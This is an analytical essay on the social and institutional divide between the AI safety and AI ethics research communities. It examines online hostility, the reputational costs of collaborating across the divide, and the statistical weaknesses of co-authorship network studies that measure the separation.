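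Even a perfect count of hostile posts would not settle the larger disagreement. Safety researchers who say that the hostility was one-sided are usually referring to what people wrote, while ethics researchers who deny it are often also thinking of jobs, media attention and access to government. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* adds that both traditional and social media overstate the conflict, which is plausible given how few people took part in the best-known exchanges.

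### After researchers left Twitter

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon dismissed much of its staff, including Rumman Chowdhury's ethics team. Musk also signed the pause letter, and his foundation was a major donor to the institute behind it. Some ethics researchers moved to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. DAIR set up its own server, where Gebru and Bender opened accounts. Many academics later chose Bluesky, which looks and works much more like the old Twitter.

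*Why Academics Are Leaving Twitter for Bluesky* (Quelle et al., 2025) traced 300,000 academics and found that only 18% had switched by early 2025. Scholars were more likely to switch when the people they followed had done so, and the rate differed by discipline and by how politically outspoken they were. Ethics researchers would therefore tend to move in clusters. Much of the AI safety community stayed on X, where the AI companies and many of their employees still announce their work, and kept using LessWrong for longer arguments.

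Mastodon shows posts in chronological order and doesn't promote those that attract the most reactions. For years its developers also left out quote posts, which make it easy to ridicule an opponent's words on Twitter. Both choices remove some of the rewards for hostility that researchers have measured elsewhere. People can still be hostile towards outsiders when talking among friends, and a server full of like-minded colleagues may make that easier.

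The split between Bluesky and X probably reduced direct clashes, because fewer of the people involved now read each other. It also removed the occasional friendly exchange. An ethicist on Bluesky may now learn what safety researchers think mainly from screenshots that other ethicists choose to share, and a safety researcher on X may see only the ethicists whom people there like to mock.

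## What it costs a researcher to work with the other side

Most researchers in both communities took no part in the quarrels on Twitter. But once prominent people had called the other community dishonest or deluded, any researcher who wrote a paper with its members or accepted its money could look disloyal. The reputational cost of association is the standing that researchers lose in their own community because of such ties.

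Critics can attack a researcher in public, organisers can stop inviting them, funders can reject their applications, and colleagues can begin to doubt their loyalty. Only the public attacks leave a clear record, because rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason and organisers don't announce whom they chose not to invite. For example, Gebru criticised Yoshua Bengio in a tweet after he cited Bostrom. Bengio is famous enough to ignore a tweet, but a doctoral student who saw it might have removed Bostrom from her bibliography.

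Bristow and colleagues explain why such caution could make the conflict worse. In a community with mixed opinions, some people are "surprising validators", whose support for an idea carries weight because their own side wouldn't expect it. A safety researcher who defends audits for racial bias would be one. If these people go quiet, each side learns about the other mainly from people who oppose it, and stereotypes become easier to believe.

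### An illustrative model

An example with invented numbers shows how hostility could prevent a collaboration. Suppose a researcher works with the other community only if the benefit exceeds the chance of public criticism multiplied by the harm it would do her. The benefit is 10 and the harm is 40. If the chance of criticism is 10%, the expected harm is 4 and she goes ahead. If the chance rises to 30%, the expected harm is 12 and she declines, although the project is as good as before and she thinks no worse of her would-be co-authors.

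Her tipping point is a 25% chance of criticism. Other people have different tipping points, because the same criticism hurts some of them more.

| Researcher | Benefit | Cost of public criticism | Declines if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Researcher in the example | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Tenured professor | 10 | 20 | 50% |

As the chance rises from 10% to 30%, the student withdraws first, the researcher in the example follows, and the professor carries on. A student has more to lose because she will soon need a job and references, and one controversial paper may be a third of everything she has published. But she may also have more to gain, and if the joint paper is worth 20 to her, her tipping point is 25% as well. Critics also have less reason to attack someone nobody has heard of. Junior researchers therefore withdraw first only if their extra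 vulnerability outweighs these advantages.

In the model, a researcher's decision to collaborate depends on how likely they think criticism is, and people who judge by angry posts may overestimate this. When a researcher stops collaborating, the remaining collaborators also become more conspicuous, which could make them more likely to be criticized. This is one possible reason few authors connect the two communities.

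### Stigma in machine learning departments

Many academics looked down on safety researchers for their choice of subject before those researchers had any public quarrel with AI ethics. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known figures in machine learning, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This attitude is partly why safety researchers built a community outside universities.

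Nobody counted the students who chose another topic because of this stigma, so the size of its effect is unknown. The stigma has clearly shrunk, even though experts still disagree about the danger, because it is hard to call a worry fringe when Hinton and Bengio share it.

Raman and her co-authors found in graduate school that mainstream computer scientists also looked down on ethics work. A student who wanted to combine safety and ethics could therefore lose standing with her department as well as with both communities.

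### Cremer and Kemp's account

The most detailed account of pressure within the existential risk field comes from two of its early-career researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. In 2021 they published a paper criticising what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the field's most influential. They argued that its moral values had shaped its supposedly scientific analysis, and that decisions about risk should be democratic. Many AI ethics researchers would agree with both points. Cremer and Kemp were not collaborating with AI ethics researchers, but their experience gives some idea of what happens to a member of the field who makes similar criticisms.

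Cremer and Kemp (2021) wrote in *Democratising Risk*, a forum post that accompanied their paper, that it was "the most emotionally draining paper we have ever written". They said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, about half of whom the pair had approached because they expected disagreement. Many reviewers engaged with the arguments and improved them. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. Senior scholars said privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cut off funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

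Cremer and Kemp did not know whether these fears were justified, and several people with influence over funding replied that they weren't. William MacAskill offered to help fund critical work. One funder wrote that such criticism wouldn't count as a "black mark" in his decisions, and another wrote that whoever had issued the warnings didn't speak for Open Philanthropy. These were public replies to two people who were getting a lot of attention, so they are weak evidence of how funders would treat an unknown applicant. But they do count against the idea that funders had ordered anyone to suppress the paper, and worried colleagues could have applied the pressure on their own.

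Another reader blamed the paper itself, which he thought covered too much and asserted points it should have argued. He said funders are entitled to stop paying for poor work. This is a serious objection, because you can't tell from a rejection letter whether a funder is turning down a bad critique or punishing a good one. Cremer and Kemp's best answer is that the strongest predictor of a hostile review was how closely the reviewer identified with effective altruism. If the paper's weaknesses explained the hostility, outsiders should have disliked it about as much. However, this was their impression of about 20 people, and effective altruists may have noticed more gaps because they knew the literature better.

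Many effective altruists privately thanked the pair for "standing in the firing line". Some said they had reached the same conclusions but asked not to be named. Their silence fits the model well, since they thought the criticism was too risky to make publicly even though they agreed with it.

### The collapse of FTX

A link can also start to harm a researcher after they have accepted it. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund promised money to many AI safety projects. That November FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed, and the fund's staff resigned. Recipients had to worry about whether the rest of their grant would arrive and whether bankruptcy lawyers would ask for the money already paid. They were also publicly connected to a fraud that, as far as anyone knows, they had no part in. In the model's terms, the chance of criticism rose sharply when it was too late to decline the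 grant.

Some of the suspicion came from within effective altruism. On 12 November, a writer on the EA Forum called for an independent investigation into whether key figures in the movement had known about the fraud, and readers gave the post 322 points. The collapse also gave earlier critics a larger audience. Two months later, Vox published an essay by Cremer (2023), *How effective altruists ignored risk*, in which she described the existential risk field as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs" and wrote that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting".

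The stigma also reached people who had no known connection to FTX. In March 2024, a VentureBeat article about Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, described effective altruism as a movement "made famous by FTX founder and jailbird Sam Bankman-Fried". The article didn't accuse Christiano of any involvement with the company.

Nobody appears to have surveyed FTX's grantees about how colleagues treated them after the company collapsed. Even with a survey, the effects of stigma would be hard to separate from those of lost funding. A former grantee who stopped working with university ethicists may have lost their trust, or may only have lost the money for the project.

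### The dispute over Paul Christiano

Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center. In the same article, VentureBeat reported that he was about to get a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute, and that staff at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), were threatening to resign. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source complained that officials had rushed the appointment through without telling anyone.

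The story relied on at least two anonymous sources who, VentureBeat said, had direct knowledge of the situation. It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. VentureBeat had asked Christiano, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the institute's director for comment, but had not heard back when it published the story.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks, such as dealing with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. He also understood why NIST's scientists, who were used to careful measurement, were apprehensive about an institute that would test for hypothetical risks. A scientist could object to such testing without caring which movement Christiano belonged to, so prejudice against effective altruists is only one possible explanation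 for the reported anger.

Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April 2024 (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). His job was to design and run tests of advanced models, focusing on abilities that could threaten national security. On the same day, Raimondo appointed Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, as a senior adviser. There appear to be no reports that anyone carried out the threat to resign.

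The institute's next crisis, in February 2025, was unrelated to Christiano's beliefs. The Trump administration planned layoffs that, according to Fortune (2025), could have been fatal to the institute because most of its staff were still on probation. Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center again, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of the company's safety practices. He evidently expected some people to see it as an endorsement. The dispute at NIST doesn't seem to have harmed his career, but few researchers have a reputation like his to fall back on.

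Two years after Christiano's appointment, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the same institute, but he was gone within a week. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites reports that he had to leave because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a department official as saying only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. If the reports are right, politicians imposed this penalty and AI ethics researchers had no part in it. A safety researcher who wants a government job may have more to fear from a former employer's disputes than from the hostility of ethicists.

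### Four forms of engagement

Published papers offer indirect evidence of what researchers are willing to do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by how their authors deal with the tensions between the two fields.

| Form of engagement | What authors do | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leave the tensions alone | About 96% | About 95% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Acknowledge the other field but keep to their own agenda | 1.36% | 2.71% |
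| Critical bridging | Set out disagreements and look for shared problems | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | 1.48% | 0.34% |

These forms probably carry different social risks. Disengagement carries almost none, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that it can protect an institution's funding from political polarisation. Coexistence is also low-risk. For example, organisers can put a fairness panel and an alignment panel on the same programme without anyone having to answer a hard question from the other side. Bridging is riskier, because an author has to take the other field's claims seriously and may annoy colleagues who don't. Confrontation invites attacks from outside the researcher's field but can win approval within it.

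Only 59 of the 3,536 papers were critical bridging. The number could be this low because bridging puts researchers at a disadvantage, or because most researchers were busy with other things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study social pressure or funding. They suspect that such factors may be the main cause of radical confrontation, and say that finding out would require fieldwork.

Safety papers were almost twice as likely as ethics papers to attempt bridging, mainly because they mention the other field more often. 40% of safety papers mention ethics, while only 25% of ethics papers mention safety. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.4% of safety papers and 4.8% of ethics papers were bridging. The overall gap therefore doesn't show that ethics researchers face worse consequences for bridging. Fear of such consequences could keep some of them from mentioning safety, but there is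 also little reason to discuss loss of control over AI in a paper on credit scoring.

The counts are also rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model's scores against their own, agreement was at first only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. Counting papers also misses the collaborations that people abandoned, which would be the main effect of a penalty for associating with the other side.

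### Researchers who cross the line

Researchers who try to combine the two kinds of work can describe the difficulties firsthand. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments. They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which people from both communities attend. Qualitative work of this kind is more established in AI ethics than in AI safety, so a technical researcher who takes it up is partly crossing between the two fields.

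One student cared about AI's effects on society, but their adviser cared about benchmarks and building artificial general intelligence. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" and make the result look like an ordinary AI doctorate. Another student, in a highly theoretical group, avoided studies with people because colleagues might think "I am just here because I'm a woman". The stereotype that links women with ethics and technical men with safety made it riskier for her to work with the other side.

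Four of the interviewees, all students, described mentors, leaders or institutions that opposed or undervalued research with people. This fits the prediction that junior researchers are the most exposed, and Bo and colleagues also conclude that such constraints affect them most. But students are also the ones with advisers, so they have more opportunity to report an unhelpful one.

Each community is suspicious of the other. A technical student thought that people in AI safety were probably prejudiced against traditional academia because they believe much of the good research comes from elsewhere. A governance researcher felt that the joint conference leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another researcher said that this year's attempts to bridge the two communities there "didn't quite work", and asked for a structured way to discuss differences without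 reflexively saying "I hate this" or "I love this".

The problem looks smaller in the survey than in these stories. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), participants rated how much various barriers had affected their research with people.

| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
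| Effect on publication | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 |

Harm to a career ranked near the bottom of the obstacles, well below lack of time and money. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another lost a major grant and had to drop a study of how people work with AI that would have cost about $300,000. Many researchers who never work with the other side may be held back by a lack of money rather than fear of their colleagues.

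However, the survey doesn't rule out that working with the other side badly damages a researcher's reputation. Its questions were about a research method, and people can run experiments on users without working with anyone from the other community. People who fear being seen with the other side are also unlikely to attend a joint conference. A few careers could also have suffered badly without changing the average much.

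### How to measure the cost

No study has directly measured what researchers lose by working with the other side. The available evidence consists of personal accounts, anonymous reports and figures collected for other purposes. It supports the claim that some researchers fear being associated with the other side, but it can't show how often that fear is justified.

An experiment could measure the actual penalty for working with the other side, as distinct from researchers' fear of it. Researchers would ask established members of both communities to assess fictional early-career applicants for a workshop. Every application would describe the same achievements, but the main co-author would be randomly assigned from the assessor's own community, the other community or an unrelated field. The third version is necessary because assessors may prefer familiar names without being biased against the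 other side. If assessors accepted 50% of applicants with a co-author from an unrelated field and 40% of those with one from the other community, the penalty would be 10 percentage points. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 390 assessments of each version.

Doctoral students would then guess the result. If they expected a penalty of 25 percentage points and the real one was five, publishing the result might be enough to bring some of them back. If the real penalty was 25 points, the students would be right to stay away, and the people choosing applicants would have to change.

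Assessors may be fairer in an experiment than in private, so a second study would have to follow real careers. A funder that receives more good proposals for joint projects than it can afford could choose among them by lottery. Researchers could then compare the invitations, grants and job offers that winners and losers receive over the next five years. They could also ask both groups each year which collaborations they had turned down and why.

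## What co-authorship records show about the separation

Co-authorship records are public and cover thousands of researchers who never posted about the dispute, though people's reasons for avoiding a collaboration can stay hidden. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that the divide between AI safety and AI ethics is a "structural reality". Its figures show that most researchers work mainly on one field's topics, but several of its conclusions go beyond what the figures support.

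A preprint of the study appeared in December 2025 and the conference version in July 2026. The main numbers are the same in both. The conference version links to the code and data but leaves out an appendix with the keyword lists, the accuracy tests and a table that changes the meaning of one of the main results.

### Sorting papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from four machine learning conferences, five natural language processing venues and three specialised conferences: FAccT, AIES and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. They compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. They then used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and remove papers mainly about other topics.

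Roytburg and Miller scored each remaining paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and any other is mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
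|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 (9.5%) | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 (18.3%) | 20,690 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 (51.0%) | 4,564 |

The language model decided which papers to keep, but the keywords alone determined their labels. In a test on 225 papers, reported in the preprint's appendix, Roytburg and Miller found that the safety keywords caught 90.7% of the safety papers and the ethics keywords caught 80% of the ethics papers. But the keywords also matched 41.3% and 56%, respectively, of the papers they should not have. Only 609 papers in the final collection were labeled mixed, so stray matches must be rarer there than in the test. The language model's filtering did better than the keyword labeling. Two human annotators agreed on 111 of 120 decisions about which papers to keep. Roytburg and Miller report this as a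 Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that figure is the raw agreement rate, 111 divided by 120, without kappa's correction for chance agreement.

The labels describe a paper's topic, not its authors' membership of a community. "Explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics keyword, so two papers on explaining loan refusals could receive different labels. "Jailbreaking" and "testing" count as safety, and "copyright" and "hate speech" as ethics, so a linguist who builds hate speech filters counts as an ethics researcher even if she has never heard of the dispute. A third of the papers come from natural language processing and only about a fifth from FAccT and AIES.

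The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the AI safety community publishes. Roytburg and Miller had fair reasons for this, including the lack of peer review and the risk of counting a paper twice, but leaving them out removes some of the people most involved in the quarrel from the data.

### Ties within each group

Roytburg and Miller linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They measured homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people, as the share of ties that join two members of the same group. Overall, 83.1% of ties did. Of the ties involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%.

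The 83.1% share of same-group ties is far higher than the roughly 50% that random pairing would produce. This baseline assumes a network of only the 1,233 pure safety authors and the 1,003 pure ethics authors. Safety authors would make up 55.1% of that network and ethics authors 44.9%. The probability that both members of a random pair work on safety is therefore 0.551 × 0.551, or about 0.30, and the probability that both work on ethics is 0.449 × 0.449, or about 0.20, for a total of about 0.50.

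Roytburg and Miller made this comparison with null models, which are artificial networks that lack the pattern being tested. In one, they kept every tie in place and reassigned the labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of ties but changed which authors the ties connected. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the real network had more same-group ties than chance could plausibly explain.

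The overall figure is higher than either group's because a tie between a safety author and an ethics author lowers both groups' percentages but counts only once in the total. In every 100 ties, about 46.9 join two safety authors, 36.2 join two ethics authors and 16.9 join one author from each group. Safety's figure is therefore 46.9 out of the 63.8 ties that include a safety author, or 73.5%, and ethics' is 36.2 out of the 53.1 that include an ethics author, or 68.2%. The overall figure counts all the same-group ties, which make up 83.1% of the total. The same calculation reproduces, to within a tenth of a percentage point, every other overall homophily figure that Roytburg and Miller give.

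This sum has no category for mixed authors, although they make up half the network. Roytburg and Miller write that the 83.1% describes ties between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which can't be right. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper, because its keywords would have to be all safety and also all ethics, so homophily among pure authors is 100% by definition. The ties between the two fields must therefore involve mixed authors. Neither version of the paper explains how these were classified, but Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each one to a single field, perhaps the one whose keywords the author matched more often. If so, the 83.1% describes people who lean towards one field, many of whom have also published on the other's topics.

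### How many researchers do both

bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, a blog post about the study, writes that a researcher who tries to do both kinds of work "basically doesn't exist". By Roytburg and Miller's count there are 2,328 of them, 51% of the authors with at least two papers.

Some of these authors are classified as mixed even though they work mainly in one field. Someone with ten papers on jailbreaking counts as mixed if a single abstract mentions transparency, and this becomes more likely as people publish more. Among authors with one paper, only 9% are mixed.

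If authors chose each paper's topic without regard to field, 59% of those with two papers and 81% of those with three would be mixed. The actual figure for everyone with two or more papers is 51%, so researchers do specialise, but not nearly as strictly as talk of two sealed communities suggests.

Computer scientists in general also move between research areas. In *Analysis of Computer Science Communities Based on DBLP*, Biryukov and Dong (2010) found that about 71% of 2,623 people who had published at leading conferences for ten years or more had worked in more than one of fourteen areas. That is higher than the 51%, but those researchers had longer careers and more areas to move between, so we can't conclude from the comparison that AI safety and AI ethics are unusually closed.

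### Homophily without a preference

Roytburg and Miller treat the 83.1% as evidence of "a powerful in-group preference". Their method would produce a high figure even if nobody had such a preference, because both the ties and the labels come from the same papers. If two students write two papers on fairness together and nothing else, those papers both create a tie between them and label them "ethics". The tie counts as homophily, although neither student has turned down a safety researcher as a co-author.

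Shuffling the labels doesn't solve this problem, because in Roytburg and Miller's study a researcher's field label depends on who her co-authors are. The method works well for traits that people have before they write anything, such as race and gender. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) applies it to computer scientists and finds that White, East Asian and Indian researchers worked with members of their own group more than chance would predict, while the results for gender were close to chance. A better test of separation between fields would label each author from earlier papers and then see whom they worked with next.

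Separate workplaces and conferences can also produce homophily. In a hypothetical field with two conferences of equal size, 90% of authors at one work on safety and 10% on ethics, and the shares are reversed at the other. If everyone picks co-authors at random from their own conference, 82% of ties will be within the same group (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), almost exactly the share Roytburg and Miller found. A null model that shuffles labels across both conferences would give an expected share of 50%, so researchers using it would find a large, statistically significant preference that doesn't exist.

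Wang, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in 252,413 papers in *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape*. They distinguish compositional homophily, which comes from pooling different fields, from behavioural homophily, which remains after accounting for the make-up of fields and papers. To separate the two, they kept the papers and fields fixed and shuffled authorships almost entirely within 1,450 narrow specialties. On a scale from 0 (no homophily) to 1 (complete separation), men and women scored 0.11, but 0.05 of that would have arisen even if nobody had considered gender. The rest was still statistically significant, so a stricter test doesn't necessarily eliminate a real preference. Nobody seems to have run such a test on AI safety and AI ethics.

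### Distance between the groups

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate two authors in the co-authorship network. An author's co-authors are one step away, and their co-authors are two. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. They describe the path to collaboration as "structurally impeded".

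The table that the published version omits makes this less impressive.

| Pairs connected within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hops | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 hops | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 hops | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five hops, 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one ethics and one safety researcher. Treating the 16.9% as evidence of a barrier between the fields would therefore also imply a barrier among ethics researchers. The average for pairs within a field, 19.3%, is also below the 21.5% obtained by shuffling the labels, which is supposed to represent chance. This is probably because mixed authors tend to have more papers, and so more co-authors, than pure ones. Shuffling gives some of these well-connected people a safety or ethics label, which raises the number of connected pairs.

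The table contains some evidence of separation. At three hops, pairs from different fields are the least likely to be connected, and safety researchers are always closer to each other than to ethics researchers. By seven hops, the gap between the cross-field figure and the within-field average is no longer statistically significant.

### Bridge authors

A bridge author is a researcher whose co-authorships connect the two communities. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest path between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 1% of authors in the network, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these paths.

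| Share of cross-group paths through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the top 1% of authors are still on 52.9% of the paths between the two groups, compared with 58.0% under the real labels. These authors are central to the network as a whole, and the division between safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points. The gap between 58.0% and the 38.3% found in a random network is larger, but it shows that collaborations among AI researchers depend more on a few hubs than they would in a random network, whatever the hubs work on. The study's abstract attributes more than 85% of bridging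 connections to 5% of *papers*, although the matching figure in the results, 88.1%, is for authors.

When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths between the fields that run through the top 1% of authors fell to zero. The top 1% has only about 46 members, so the removal almost certainly took out all of them. The share also falls to zero in both null models, so this result doesn't show that the exchange between the fields is "tenuous", as Roytburg and Miller called it. Nor does it support bradleclerc's stronger claim that the two communities are "completely disconnected" without these people. Paths between the fields still exist after the removal, and 81.8% of them run through the top 5%.

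Roytburg and Miller have better evidence that a minority of authors accounts for most of the collaboration between the two communities. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, about one in eleven, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share of co-authorship ties between the communities fell from about 17% to 9%.

*What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by a group of social science doctoral students, suggests that AI safety relies on a small number of connectors within the field as well as at its boundary with AI ethics. The post maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers. Researchers with more than one affiliation were under 10% of the authors but over 60% of the quarter who most often connected others. The students chose the papers by hand, and commenters objected that 200 was too few.

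A bridge author may not be trying to bring the two fields together. A professor who supervises one student on jailbreaking and another on gender bias connects the fields in the network, even if the students never discuss each other's work. A doctoral student who organises joint workshops but publishes only on fairness wouldn't count as a bridge.

### Problems that both fields study

If the two fields had nothing in common, that would explain their separation, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked for overlap by mapping the problems that 3,555 papers address. They listed the risks and remedies for each field, and one of them assigned every paper up to three categories from the combined lists. Nobody repeated the assignments independently, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

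The two fields' topics overlap considerably. Among papers that don't discuss the tension between the fields, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list. Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, how to find out what people value, and how systems fail on data unlike their training data. Researchers in both fields also have doubts about testing. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks don't define what they measure, and safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may only detect whether the sentence contains a negation.

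Safety and ethics researchers don't always need to work together on the problems they share. When data change, safety researchers mostly ask whether the system still performs well, and ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair to everyone. Explainability research includes both giving a rejected applicant a reason they can act on and diagramming the circuits inside a neural network. Some topics belong almost entirely to one field, such as facial recognition and people's ability to appeal against automated decisions in ethics, and backdoor attacks and collusion between AI agents in safety.

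The papers that engage most with the other field, whether to build bridges or to attack it, often deal with values, such as whose preferences an AI system should follow. None of the 59 bridging papers is about making models robust to attack, compared with a fifth of the papers that ignore the dispute. This is easier to explain by specialisation than by hostility, since an engineer can work on robustness without taking a position on moral philosophy.

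### Hostility or ordinary specialisation

Roytburg and Miller infer from the overlap in topics that the barriers between the fields are "more social and institutional" than intellectual. But that phrase covers very different things, from fear of being seen with the wrong people to working in different buildings.

In *Structural and socioacademic communities of a network*, Rodriguez compared clusters of co-authors with their members' characteristics, such as country and academic position. The clusters matched department and institution best, and this seems to hold even in research groups that span several disciplines and universities. FAccT's lawyers and sociologists rarely share a department with people who study neural networks, and the two communities also train their members differently.

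Some research fields are isolated even though they have no feud with other fields. In *Structure and Dynamics of Research Collaboration in Computer Science*, Bird, Barr and colleagues compared fourteen areas and found that cryptographers work closely with each other and little with anyone else. Theorists also kept largely to their own area, while researchers in data mining and software engineering published across many areas. The usual explanation for cryptographers' isolation is that the mathematics takes years to learn.

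Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rarely found papers that try to discredit the other field, which also fits specialisation, although a count of papers can't show collaborations that people avoided. The two explanations can also reinforce each other, because people who never work together find it easier to believe the worst of each other, which gives them another reason not to collaborate.

### Comparisons that would separate the two

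bradleclerc compares the 83.1% with a study of Brazilian researchers, in which 35.2% of collaborations crossed disciplines and 64.8% did not. The post concedes that the numbers don't map onto each other directly. Random pairing gives about 50% same-group ties with two equal groups but only 10% with ten, so the two percentages start from different baselines.

A fair comparison would apply Roytburg and Miller's procedure, with the same keyword scores and two-paper minimum, to other pairs of subfields, such as privacy with interpretability, or machine translation with hate speech. The pairs should be about as large as safety and ethics and about as similar in subject. If pairs with no hostility between their researchers also score between 80% and 85%, the figure for safety and ethics is just what this method gives for two specialties. If they score around 65%, something besides specialization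 is keeping safety and ethics researchers apart, and hostility becomes a serious possible explanation.

Comparing papers from before and after the open letters of 2023 would be more direct. The six years of data include 2,115 papers from 2020 to 2022 and 3,146 from 2024 and 2025. Papers from 2023 are best left out, because papers take months to write and review. The data are much less useful for studying the effect of Gebru's dismissal in December 2020, because they include only one year before it.

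A fall in co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers wouldn't be enough to show that hostility caused it, because ChatGPT changed what nearly everyone in AI was working on during the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cross-field ties fell from 20% to 14% between safety and ethics, and from 20% to 17% between two similar subfields that weren't in conflict. The wider changes in AI would account for three points of the fall, and the other three would be specific to safety and ethics. Hostility would be the more likely cause if the fall was steepest among people who had followed the arguments on Twitter and absent among those who had not.

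In the fairest test, researchers would follow pairs of authors who had never worked together, and use their earlier papers, universities and mutual co-authors to predict how likely they were to start. If pairs from opposite communities still collaborated less often than equally well-matched pairs from the same community, specialisation and geography could not explain the difference.

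## Whether common opponents bring the two communities together

Since late 2022 the AI ethics and AI safety communities have had a common opponent in accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible and see worries about both bias and extinction as excuses for slowing down. Social psychologists have found that hostile groups can become friendlier when they have to solve a problem together, but the evidence is stronger for shared work than for shared enemies.

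### Shared goals at Robbers Cave

The most famous evidence comes from Muzafer Sherif's holiday camps. In 1954 he and his colleagues took 22 boys of about eleven, who didn't know each other, to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys spent the first week in two separate groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The researchers then held a tournament with prizes only for the winning group, and within days the boys were burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

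Bringing the groups together for meals and films didn't help, and the boys threw food at each other. Sherif then created problems that neither group could solve alone. The boys had to find a fault in the water supply, pool their money to hire a film, and pull a stalled truck with a rope. Hostility faded over several tasks. Before these tasks, fewer than a tenth of the friends the boys named came from the other group. Afterwards the figure was about 36% among the Rattlers and 23% among the Eagles.

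Sherif had tried giving two groups of boys a common enemy at an earlier camp in 1949, where boys from both groups formed a softball team to play against outsiders. This eased the tension for a while, but he avoided the method at Robbers Cave because uniting two groups against a third makes the conflict larger.

The study has serious weaknesses. It covered only two groups and had no comparison camp without the joint tasks, so some of the improvement could have come from time passing after the tournament. The writer Gina Perry later found in Sherif's archives that a similar camp in 1953 had failed. The boys there made friends before the researchers divided them, and when the staff tried to start a fight with hostile pranks, the boys suspected the staff. This failure mainly casts doubt on Sherif's account of how conflict starts, but it also shows how much his results depended on what the adults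 arranged.

### One larger group

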